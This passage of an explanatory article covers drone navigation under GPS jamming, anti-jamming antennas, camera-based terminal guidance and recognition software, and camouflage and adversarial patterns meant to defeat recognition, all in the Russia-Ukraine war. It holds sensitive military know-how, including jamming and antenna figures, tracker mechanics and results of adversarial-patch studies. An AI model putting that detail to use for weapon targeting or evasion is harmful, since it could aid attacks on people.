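| GMLRS rocket | Nearly 70% in 2022, about 30% in 2023–24, often about 8% in 2025 | Militarnyi |
| JDAM bomb | Over 60% for much of 2023, with a low in July | The Washington Post |
| GBU-39 bomb | Nearly 90% after deliveries began in November 2023 | The Washington Post |

The GMLRS figures reflect several causes, because Russian air defences also learned to shoot the rockets down and Ukrainian crews struggled to get accurate coordinates. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, shows more clearly how each side responded to the other. Ukraine received it in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. In April, leaked American documents revealed concern about the jamming, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. The United States delivered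 a more resistant version in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July.

Excalibur did not get a comparable fix in time. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using it before the United States ended deliveries in late 2023, partly because each shot needed slow calculations and programming. By May 2025 the US Army was working to make Excalibur more resistant to interference, according to *U.S. Army partnerships bring critical Assured PNT capabilities to American soldiers* (Wilson, 2025). It was also introducing a guidance kit for ordinary shells that uses M-code, an encrypted military GPS signal. Encryption makes a signal very hard to forge, but a strong enough jammer can still drown it out.

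Wilson counts more than 300,000 older GPS receivers that the Army still has to update. In July 2026, Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force expected to finish testing M-code receivers for ships and aircraft in fiscal 2027, two decades after the first satellite to carry the signal was launched. A new long-range shell meant to stay precise without GPS should enter service by fiscal 2030, according to Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*.

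### How an FPV crew manages without satellites

Many FPV drones, like those Jajcay flew, carry no satellite receiver. A basic receiver is cheap but would often be jammed or spoofed near the front, and a well-protected one costs and weighs much more. Reusable camera drones use satellite navigation to hover in place and to fly home after losing their pilot's signal, but a single-use attack drone has little need to do either.

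The crew navigates by landmarks instead. The pilot follows a road or tree line to the next feature that both pilot and navigator can recognise, such as a bridge or river bend, while the navigator checks the map and calls the turns. They need to know where the drone is relative to these landmarks, but don't need its coordinates.

People can do this even when the map is out of date. A navigator who knows that shelling has flattened a village can still recognise its crossroads. But crews get lost too, particularly in fog or over unfamiliar ground.

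### Counting every movement from the start

The oldest substitute for satellites is inertial navigation. Sensors measure how the aircraft accelerates and turns, and a computer adds up those movements from a known starting point. The sensors don't rely on any outside signal that an enemy could jam.

The weakness is that errors add up as well. An accelerometer with a constant error, or bias, of b reports an acceleration that isn't there. The computer adds it up once to get speed and again to get distance, so after a time t the position is wrong by:

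position error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute, 450 metres after five and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A drone flying 10 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes, by which time the error is about 650 metres. An error of less than a tenth of a degree in the computer's estimate of which way is down has the same effect, because the computer then counts a little of gravity as forward or sideways acceleration.

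With a hundredth of the sensor bias, the position error after ten minutes would be only 18 metres, but sensors that good are too expensive for most single-use drones. Weapons with short flights can use less accurate ones. Russian glide bombs, for example, combine satellite and inertial guidance. If a bomb loses the satellite signal, it continues on inertial guidance and becomes less accurate with time and distance, according to UNITED24 Media. Ukraine reportedly attacks these bombs' satellite navigation with a system called Lima, which combines jamming, spoofing and cyber interference.

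### Finding the way with a camera

A downward-facing camera can slow this drift. Software picks out small details on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, and measures how far they move from one picture to the next. If the software also has the drone's height, it can convert that movement into distance travelled. The error now grows mainly with distance, so a system that misjudges distance by 2% would be 200 metres out after 10 kilometres.

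Map matching can remove the accumulated error. The computer finds where the camera's images best fit stored satellite pictures of the area, and each good match gives the drone a fresh position. Cruise missiles have used versions of this for decades. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, including one that compares the terrain below with an internal map.

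Both camera methods need distinctive features on the ground. Fresh snow hides edges and field boundaries, and a large ploughed field looks much the same everywhere. At night an ordinary camera sees little, and a thermal camera costs more and produces a picture that may not resemble the stored one. Low cloud can hide the ground altogether. Map matching also depends on the ground staying unchanged, which is unlikely where artillery destroys buildings and woods. Repeated patterns are a particular danger because one rectangular field with a row of trees may closely match another several kilometres away. Such a false match resembles spoofing because it gives the computer a precise but wrong position.

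Russia has nevertheless put such systems into use on the Geran, its family of long-range attack drones descended from Iran's Shahed. In October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said the Geran-4 and Geran-5 had gained optical terrain-matching navigation, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, describes a newer version whose optical system keeps it accurate under satellite jamming, including on the final approach. She adds that Ukraine already has some countermeasures.

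### The contest over antennas

Another approach is to protect the satellite signal itself. An ordinary antenna picks up signals from many directions, including the jammer's. A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) has several small antennas, called elements, side by side. A jammer's wave reaches each element at a slightly different moment, so the electronics can delay and combine the elements' outputs to make that wave cancel out. Signals from other directions mostly survive. It helps that the satellites are overhead and most jammers are on the ground. The same method can suppress a spoofer that transmits from a single place.

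In principle, an antenna with n elements can cancel interference from n − 1 directions, so defenders need more jammers to attack from more directions at once. According to Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?*, Russia's Kometa antennas had four elements early in the full-scale war and later eight, and a Chinese model with 16 appeared in March 2025. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Russian drones would probably carry antennas with 20 elements that month. In October, photographs showed a 32-element antenna from a crashed Geran-4. The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone* (2026) found that it closely resembled a design by the Chinese company Harxon.

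By November the new antenna was affecting Ukraine's defences, though one crashed drone doesn't show how common it is. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites intelligence officials and experts who said Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. The theory also gives roughly twice as many for a change from 16 elements to 32.

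According to Militarnyi's *Kometa*, the Russian maker says its antenna withstands interference 100,000 times as strong as an ordinary receiver can. At that strength, a jammer that defeats an ordinary receiver from 10 kilometres away would have to come within about 32 metres of the antenna, because its signal weakens with the square of distance. The antenna can resist only a few jammers at once. The company's director said that two jamming systems would be enough to defeat the smallest model, at 60 grams, and five would defeat the 135-gram version.

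Stronger protection is much heavier. Harxon's 32-element antenna is 39 centimetres square, weighs up to 6.5 kilograms and draws up to 90 watts, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*. A Geran-5, which carries a 90-kilogram payload, has room for it, but an FPV drone that lifts about 1.5 kilograms of explosive does not.

### The price of checking one sensor against another

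An automatic system has the weaknesses of every input it relies on, but comparing inputs can limit the damage. If the satellite receiver and the camera give different positions for the drone, the computer can detect an error but can't tell which input is wrong. A third input can show which is wrong, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as one of the others. Inertial sensors and a satellite receiver fail for different reasons, but snow can disrupt motion tracking and map matching at once.

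Human operators can also have unreliable information. Misreported coordinates caused most of Excalibur's early misses, and an FPV pilot depends on a single video feed. But the crew already has other sources to compare, such as the reconnaissance drone's video and its own knowledge of the area, and these add no weight to the attack drone. An autonomous drone has to carry its extra sensors and loses them with every attack.

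The computer is becoming a small part of that cost. In December 2026, Kryzhanivska reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites run on widely available boards costing about $100. Such a board would add about a sixth to the price of a $600 FPV drone, which already has a camera. But an FPV camera usually faces forward at low altitude, while satellite pictures are taken from directly overhead, so the two views are hard to match. A better camera, up-to-date maps and testing in different seasons would all cost extra.

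## How a drone locks on to a target by camera, and when it loses it

An FPV drone's forward-facing camera is badly placed for matching the ground to a map, but it suits the last few hundred metres of an attack. This terminal guidance needs no coordinates, because a person picks the target and the onboard computer only has to keep it in the picture and steer towards it.

### From the pilot's mark to impact

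CSIS describes how pilots use the VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance module that drone manufacturers named as one of the most widely used. The pilot flies to the area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged view in one corner and a reading of interference strength. If jamming starts to break up the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. This helps against jammers along the front line if the drone can cross the jammed zone in a straight line and the pilot regains the video on the far side.

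When the target comes into view, the pilot marks it and switches on the lock, and the computer takes over the steering. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone with the control stick, for instance towards thinner armour on a tank. If the link drops, the drone carries on to the target and nobody can call off the attack, even if the pilot marked the wrong vehicle or a civilian approaches the target.

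After the lock, the computer processes each new picture, typically about 30 times a second. Software called a tracker finds where the marked patch of the image has moved since the last picture. Gyroscopes measure how far the drone has turned, so the computer can separate the target's movement from the camera's. A flight program then adjusts the propellers so that the drone's path meets the target's.

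A drone has to aim ahead of a moving target. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, and in that time a truck crossing in front of it at 40 kilometres an hour travels 40 metres. A drone that always pointed at the truck's current position would curve round and end up chasing it from behind. Sailors have long known that a ship that comes closer while staying on the same compass bearing is on a collision course. Guided missiles have used the same principle for decades, turning until the direction to the target stops changing. A camera suits this method because it measures direction well, although a single camera doesn't measure distance.

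According to CSIS, chasing a target from behind is easiest for a pilot, because the drone closes the gap more slowly and the pilot has more time for corrections. Head-on, the gap closes so fast that the pilot has to predict where the target will be, and from the side the pilot has to keep correcting all the way in. CSIS also puts the delay on the pilot's link at two to three seconds, during which the truck would move another 22 to 33 metres. That figure probably describes poor or relayed links, since analogue video normally arrives within a tenth of a second. When the delay does last seconds, an onboard computer helps even without jamming, because it processes the picture as soon as the camera takes it.

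A camera lock helps against jamming at the target only if the software can lock on from outside the jammer's range. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A pilot who can mark the target from 400 metres hands control to the software before the jamming takes effect. If the software can't hold a target until the drone is 150 metres away, the pilot loses the link before the software can take over.

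### Following a patch and recognising a vehicle

The simplest tracker stores a small patch of the picture around the pilot's mark. In the next picture, it slides that patch over the surrounding area and takes the best match of light and dark as the target's new position. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the feature to the focus tracking that any decent camera has had for years. The tracker has no information about what the object is, so it will follow a tank, a shed or a bright puddle in the same way.

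A very cheap processor can do this. If the patch is 32 pixels square and the software tries every position within 20 pixels of the last one, it makes about 1.7 million pixel comparisons per picture.

This simplicity also causes the tracker's typical errors. A vehicle grows in the picture as the drone approaches and changes shape as it turns, so the tracker has to keep refreshing its stored patch. Each refresh can take in a little of the background, until the patch contains more background than vehicle. A shadow can also change the vehicle's brightness, a tree can hide it for a second, or a similar vehicle can drive past and match the patch just as well. The lock may then shift to something else, and the computer will steer the drone towards it as steadily as before.

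A target recogniser is a model that labels objects in an image. Engineers give it many pictures in which people have drawn boxes around tanks, trucks and soldiers, and training adjusts the model until its boxes match theirs. In flight it can search each new camera image separately, so it may find a truck again after a tree has hidden it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module called TFL-1, told the Kyiv Independent that recognising targets through shadows and tree lines was among the biggest changes in its software.

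Software that recognises objects can also correct a mark that misses the target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex said the guidance system had a "memory bank" trained on cars and motorcycles, and that it adjusted to a car by itself if Mex put the mark some distance away. The article gives that distance as 2 to 3 kilometres, but metres would fit the description much better.

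This ability takes a lot of computing. The Kyiv Independent reports that much Ukrainian vision software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8. The smallest standard version of YOLOv8 needs nearly 9 billion operations for one 640-pixel image, about 5,000 times as many as the tracker in the example. At 30 images a second, it needs about 260 billion operations a second. Kostiuk and colleagues describe drones with accelerator chips that perform tens of trillions of operations a second. But such chips add cost and heat and use battery power, so developers of single-use drones try to shrink the model or run it on fewer images.

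A recogniser's mistakes are also harder to foresee than a tracker's. An engineer can guess that a tracker will have trouble with a grey car on a grey road, but it is much harder to guess which barn a trained model will label as a truck. Errors become more common when the scene differs from the training pictures, which engineers call distribution shift. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge stock of combat footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. She said models trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but couldn't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. In terminal guidance, the pilot is supposed to have made that distinction already.

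Many systems combine the two methods. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One program tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept updating the truck's outline. In a design like this, the tracker quickly locates the target in each video frame, and the network keeps background from filling the tracker's stored patch.

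### How many pixels a target fills

Neither method can use detail that the camera didn't record. The width of a target in the picture depends on its size, its distance, the number of pixels in the image and the angle the lens takes in:

pixels across the target = image width in pixels × target width / (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

A camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip twice as wide as its distance from the target. At 500 metres the strip is 1,000 metres wide, so each pixel in an image 640 pixels wide covers about 1.6 metres, and a 3-metre-wide vehicle spans about 2 pixels. At 100 metres it spans about 10. The table gives the vehicle's width in pixels for other cameras.

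| Camera | 500 m | 300 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels, 90-degree view | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,280 pixels, 90-degree view | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| 640 pixels, 30-degree view | 7 | 12 | 36 |
| 1,280 pixels, 30-degree view | 14 | 24 | 72 |

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, measured how much detail people need in an image. Converted to pixels, his results mean that an observer has an even chance of noticing an object when it is about 2 pixels across, of telling a tank from a truck at about 8, and of naming the model at about 13. With the basic camera, the vehicle doesn't reach 8 pixels until the drone is 120 metres away. Johnson's thresholds are for human eyes, but software is also limited by the lack of detail.

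This explains why the Ukrainian manufacturer complained in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. A spot 2 pixels wide could be a truck, a bush or a heap of earth. The pilot copes better because the navigator can see a reconnaissance drone's picture and say what the spot is. A tracker can follow a spot without recognising it, as long as the spot stands out from the ground. But a spot this small has no visible shape, so the tracker may mistake a nearby bush for it.

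Jammers make locking on harder. The pilot has to hand over to the computer at 300 metres, the edge of a portable jammer's reach, where the vehicle fills only 3 pixels in the basic camera's picture.

A camera with more pixels helps with tracking, but doubling the width and height of the image gives the computer four times as much to process, unless it examines only the part around the target. If the sensor stays the same size, each pixel also collects less light, which makes the picture worse at dusk. Many FPV drones still send analogue video to the pilot, so a guidance module may need a second, digital camera or a replacement for the first one.

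A narrower lens gains more detail for less money, but it makes the target easier to lose. With a 90-degree view, the drone's nose can swing 45 degrees before a target in the centre leaves the picture. With a 30-degree view the limit is 15 degrees, which a gust or a sharp turn can exceed. The narrower lens also magnifies shaking. A one-degree wobble shifts the image by about 6 pixels with the wide lens and 21 with the narrow one. Pilots also need the wide view to avoid trees and follow landmarks. A zoom lens or a second camera would provide both views, but either adds weight and another part that can fail. Enlarging part of the picture on the pilot's screen makes the target easier to mark, but it adds detail only if the camera records more than the video link can carry.

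A thermal camera for night vision probably costs several times as much as the computer that uses its images to guide the drone. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives 18,500 hryvnias as the price of a Vyriy-10 drone with the TFL-1 guidance module. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, a different drone with the same module and a thermal camera, costs 48,000, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Some of the difference of nearly $700 reflects the different aircraft, but the module itself costs only $50 to $100. A thermal camera makes a warm engine stand out against cold ground, day or night. But it often has fewer pixels than a daylight camera, and a vehicle that has stood still for hours may be no warmer than the field around it.

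### Why early systems lost their targets

In the best-known failure, a Lancet-3 swerved from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris. The tracker may have shifted from the vehicle to a patch of the image that matched better, but the video, published in January 2024, would look the same if a recogniser had mistaken the debris for a vehicle.

Later events suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. Since the autumn of 2023, Lancet videos had often shown a box around the target and the words "target locked". In mid-February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that both had been missing for about two weeks and concluded that the manufacturer had withdrawn the software. Three drone experts consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* thought he was probably right. According to the article, outsiders couldn't confirm this without Russian documents or the drone's code. They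 couldn't even tell from the videos whether the software was steering the drone or only marking the target for its operator.

The feature later came back in another form. SOFX reports that Lancet displays began to show the type of vehicle instead of the general lock message, which suggests that the manufacturer had added a target recogniser, software that sorts objects into classes. The videos are not evidence of how often it identifies vehicles correctly, because Russian channels choose which ones to publish.

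*Robot war is delayed*, by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who in May 2025 called machine vision "raw" and said it had trouble with moving targets and at 500 metres. The article found that Ukrainian systems did very well on training grounds but gave mixed results in battle. More than 40 Ukrainian teams were developing guidance at the time, and the makers of the VGI-9 said many of them were rushing unfinished products to the army. The manufacturer may therefore have been right about the systems it had tried, but its verdict may not apply to the best ones then available.

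Soldiers in the same article also disagreed. An anonymous drone operator said guidance did little against jamming, because a jammed drone wouldn't get near the target, but valued it where hills or the curve of the Earth cut the link. The drone might not hit the exact spot, the operator said, but without guidance it would be much less likely to hit anything. Ihor Raikov of the Khartiia brigade said Russian troops hid so well that only a person could find and mark them. That is a much stronger objection to recognisers that search for targets than to trackers that follow a target a person has marked.

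Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, also acknowledged that operators couldn't direct the drone to a particular point, such as a weak spot on a tank. This is partly because one pixel of the basic camera covers about 30 centimetres of the tank at 100 metres, and a tracker that aims for the middle of the patch can't tell the front of the turret from the back. CSIS found that Ukrainian crews expected a hit within a "reasonable" radius. A hit that close is enough to wreck a truck but may only damage a tank.

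Vegetation and weather also interfere with targeting. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reported that the software struggled to follow soldiers in woodland and that finding targets was especially hard in summer, when the trees are in leaf. It showed more promise against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. In a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone that was supposed to find a car from earlier photographs. Because this was a training field, the operators could let the drone wander for about 20 minutes until it found its way again.

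By September 2026 both of the manufacturer's complaints seemed out of date. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) reported that six of seven makers had passed a Brave1 test. The test required drones to lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. In October a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the software could detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see, and draw a square around it.

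Long ranges had been published before the "raw" remark. In March 2025 CSIS reported that the range of target recognition in combat had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre, with 2 kilometres possible in good conditions. The maker of the ZIR module said it could lock on from 1 kilometre and hit within about 90 centimetres. At 1 kilometre a 3-metre vehicle fills a single pixel of the basic FPV camera's image, so these figures must come from better cameras or narrower lenses. CSIS relied on interviews with manufacturers and officials, and its average covers more than cheap FPV drones. The manufacturer in May was talking about small quadcopters with ordinary cameras, so differences in equipment explain much of the apparent contradiction.

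### What TFL-1 and Skynode S do

The TFL-1, which The Fourth Law put on sale in July 2025, is a small computer and camera that fits where an FPV drone's front camera usually sits. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, drawing on a report in Le Monde, lists three modes. In green mode the pilot flies, in red the computer steers, and blue adds a stronger neural network for armoured vehicles.

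Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports the maker's claim that the computer can take over for the last 500 metres. The company also says the module greatly raises the success rate of missions, but that claim depends heavily on what the buyer compares it with. Its partner Vyriy markets the combination as "fire-and-forget", meaning the drone needs no help after the lock. Before the lock, the pilot still has to fly the drone to within 500 metres, find the target, judge whether it is worth attacking and mark it.

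Users' reports support the range but describe more modest results. A soldier involved in one unit's trials told Le Monde that the module could track a moving target from 400 metres, and all of that unit's first ten launches hit. In the 412th Nemesis brigade, a pilot with the call sign Jazz said about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Velhan doesn't say what counted as a success or how the same pilots did without the module. Tony, an engineer in the brigade, said reliable guidance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially when it came to recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

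Praise from the 58th brigade is harder to weigh. Its commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, said its pilots had used the TFL-1 since March 2025 and called it "a system that really works", but his statement, carried by dev.ua, came out with the maker's announcement. Mex, from the same brigade, told reporters that a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without guidance. Pavlov and Hunder don't name the system Mex used.

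By July 2026, The Fourth Law's module was also available built into the Kolibri, a certified drone from one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, according to DroneXL (2026). Earlier customers had often bought it as an add-on. Factory fitting saves units the work of installing the module, but a person still picks every target.

Skynode S, a computer from the Swiss-American company Auterion, does much the same job. It runs Auterion's own operating system and flies on the Shrike, an FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company Skyfall. In July 2026 the two companies began delivering 50,000 Shrikes with Skynode S to Ukraine, with German government funding (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, Janes). That is five times the 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones Ukraine began buying in 2024, but less than 1% of the 7 million drones it planned to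 make in 2026.

Auterion says the operator marks a target in the camera picture, and the drone then locks on and flies into it without manual piloting. The company says this works against moving targets and without satellite navigation or a radio link. However, the operator needs live video to mark the target, so the drone can do without the radio link only after that. These are the maker's claims, and Rozouvan gives neither a lock-on range nor a soldier's account of using the system.

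### The case for simple vision

In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues, writing for the French institute Ifri, judged that computer vision was outperforming more complex AI in terminal guidance because it was faster and cheaper. They added that systems like the VGI-9 follow fixed rules that reliably link detection to attack. Computer vision also includes trained recognisers, so the comparison makes most sense as one between simple trackers and large trained models.

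A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second. If its software needs a fifth of a second to process each picture, the drone flies more than 5 metres between course corrections. A tracker that handles 30 pictures a second corrects the course about once a metre. A faster chip would let a large model keep up, but the buyer would lose one with every drone.

The practical advantage of a simple tracking algorithm over a trained network is that engineers can more easily work out which scenes will make it fail, and can warn pilots about them. Kostiuk and colleagues base their argument for reliability on simple algorithms being deterministic, meaning that the same picture always produces the same result. That argument is weaker, because a trained network with fixed settings can be deterministic too.

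The evidence for this judgement is also thin. Kostiuk and colleagues cite a May 2025 page by the maker of the VGI-9, which had a product to sell, and report no test comparing the two methods. The VGI-9 isn't clearly a simple system either. Its developers told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that it cleaned up the picture, found outlines, and then used a neural network to recognise objects and movement. Kostiuk and colleagues also write that more advanced teams were fielding trained models, which keep the lock when the view is cluttered or something partly hides the target. The Fourth Law runs a neural network on a module that costs no more than $100.

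The case for a simple tracker is strongest when the target is a vehicle on open ground and the drone has only a few seconds of flight left. The pilot has already found the vehicle and decided to attack it, so the tracker only has to follow a patch that contrasts with the road. Among trees and shadows, a trained model can be worth the extra cost because it can find the same vehicle again. A weapon without a pilot would need software to recognise the target even on open ground, because nobody would be there to mark it for the tracker.

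## Decoys, camouflage and other ways an enemy defeats target recognition

Jamming can't stop a drone that needs no link, but an enemy can still change what the drone's camera records. This affects a tracker less, because it follows whatever the pilot has marked. A target recogniser has to identify a truck by its appearance, so changing how trucks look can defeat it.

Distribution shift is the difference between the pictures a recogniser was trained on and those it receives in use. Snow covering the fields, mud hiding a truck's paint and shelling that tears off its doors can all cause it. Armies also cause it deliberately with nets, smoke and inflatable tanks. Crews weld metal cages onto tanks mainly to keep drones away from the armour, but covering a tank with a sheet-metal shed also changes its outline. The newest source is the computed pattern, also called an adversarial pattern, which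 researchers adjust by computer until a particular model fails on it. To a person it usually looks like a brightly coloured sticker.

### Why an enemy is worse than bad weather

An enemy can notice which of its trucks survive and make the others look like them. Camouflage can therefore be adapted to a recogniser's weaknesses, whereas snow falls on trucks regardless of how hard they are to detect.

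Suppose a recogniser misses 5% of plain trucks and 80% of trucks under a certain kind of net. Its overall miss rate depends on how common the nets are:

overall miss rate = (share of plain trucks × 5%) + (share of netted trucks × 80%)

If a recogniser misses 5% of trucks without camouflage nets and 80% of trucks with them, it misses 6.5% of all trucks when 2% have nets, and a buyer would probably be satisfied. If the enemy then puts nets on 90% of its trucks, the same software misses 72.5%. The average miss rate on last month's footage is therefore a poor guide to next month's results.

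The enemy has to learn which disguises work, though, and that is hard to do in combat. A driver who gets through doesn't know whether the net helped or the Ukrainian drone's battery ran out. An army would learn much faster if it captured a working guidance module and could test disguises on it.

### Nets and branches in a controlled test

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University measured how ordinary camouflage affects a recognition model. They trained the model on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of those types under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor.

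Their score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a model finds each vehicle, identifies its type and draws a tight box around it, and it falls with false alarms, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that the model found 57% of the vehicles.

| Test photographs | Model trained on plain vehicles | Model also trained on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
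| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Nets | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

For the last column, Stein and colleagues had an image generator add camouflage to the training photographs. This recovered 44% of the loss, even though the recogniser's training included no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. It didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, which the generator drew badly until the researchers gave it examples.

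Most of the test photographs were close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were easy to see. The model's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as the Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks. Camouflage might reduce a drone's accuracy less than these scores suggest if the drone only has to find a tank of any type. But it might also reduce accuracy more, because an FPV camera several hundred metres away records far less detail than a close-up.

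### Computed patterns seen from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested computed patterns on a model trained to find cars in overhead photographs. They first pasted the patterns into street pictures taken from about 40 metres up. Without a pattern, the model scored 56 on the same kind of scale. Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light and colour cut that to 34, while a computed pattern on the car's roof cut it much further, to 6, in clear conditions.

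But a random pattern in the same place cut the score to 20. Covering part of the roof with anything unfamiliar therefore accounts for 72% of the fall, and computing the pattern accounts for the rest. The roof figures don't support Woo and Lee's view that the computed designs are the main cause of the lower scores.

They also report results for printed patterns on or around three real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres. These patterns reduced the model's confidence to between 20 and 75% of its normal level. If the model's normal confidence is 0.95 and it reports a car whenever its confidence is above 0.5, a fall to 20% of the normal level leaves 0.19 and hides the car, but a fall to 75% leaves 0.71 and the model still finds it. They credit a 2022 study by Du and colleagues in their results table, so the filming is probably not a new experiment. The patterns' designers had full access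 to the model, which an army would rarely have.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) report much less alarming results in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They restricted their roof decals to colours that a real printer had produced and tested them on 2,534 simulated aerial views of vehicles. Against four models that draw boxes around vehicles, the computed decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control decal of the same size.

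Models that mark a vehicle's exact pixels were easier to fool, but only from close by and almost directly overhead. The decals fooled one of these models 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but less than 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. They never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical, which is roughly the angle from which an FPV drone on a shallow approach would see a roof. In a steep dive at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 30 metres in about a second, so fooling the model at that point might be too late to save the truck. A higher-resolution camera would shift these distances.

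Shrestha and colleagues also stuck a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. If its true success rate were 13.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no success in 21 independent attempts. That rate is their upper limit, and it doesn't rule out the 12.1% that their simulation predicted. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, and counting each position as a single attempt raises the limit to about 35%.

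Other physical tests are just as small. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested camouflage on 18-centimetre printed cars in front of aerial photographs projected onto a whiteboard. The camouflage lowered the detector's confidence, but there were too few pictures to measure its accuracy reliably.

A computed pattern can also give a vehicle away. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that most of the patterns it tested were easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. A developer who knows about a pattern can train a model to detect it.

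### Stripes, tyres and mannequins in Ukraine

Russia tried cheap visual tricks well before target recognition software was common on small drones. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed strategic bombers with car tyres across their wings. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, cites a 2024 statement by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that the tyres made it difficult for "a lot of computer vision models" to identify a plane. This is the closest an official has come to confirming that such a trick works, but Moore gave no figures and didn't describe a particular attack.

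In late May 2026, Russian supply trucks began to appear with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then attacking supply routes far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone whose software can suggest targets to its operator. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that experts thought the paint was probably meant to fool computer vision, since it does little to hide a truck from people. Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, said that striped trucks no longer resemble the pictures a model learned from. His laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model may depend on a few very specific features and fail when they disappear.

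There is no public evidence that the stripes saved any trucks. Showing that they did would require comparing striped and plain trucks attacked by the same drones on the same roads, and neither army has published such a comparison. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes doubted they would affect modern software. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24 that they would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, because paint doesn't change what a vehicle looks like in infrared.

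The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that either army had used a pattern computed to defeat a particular model. Printing such a pattern would be easy, but getting a copy of the right model would be much harder, and a pattern that defeats one company's software may not work against another's.

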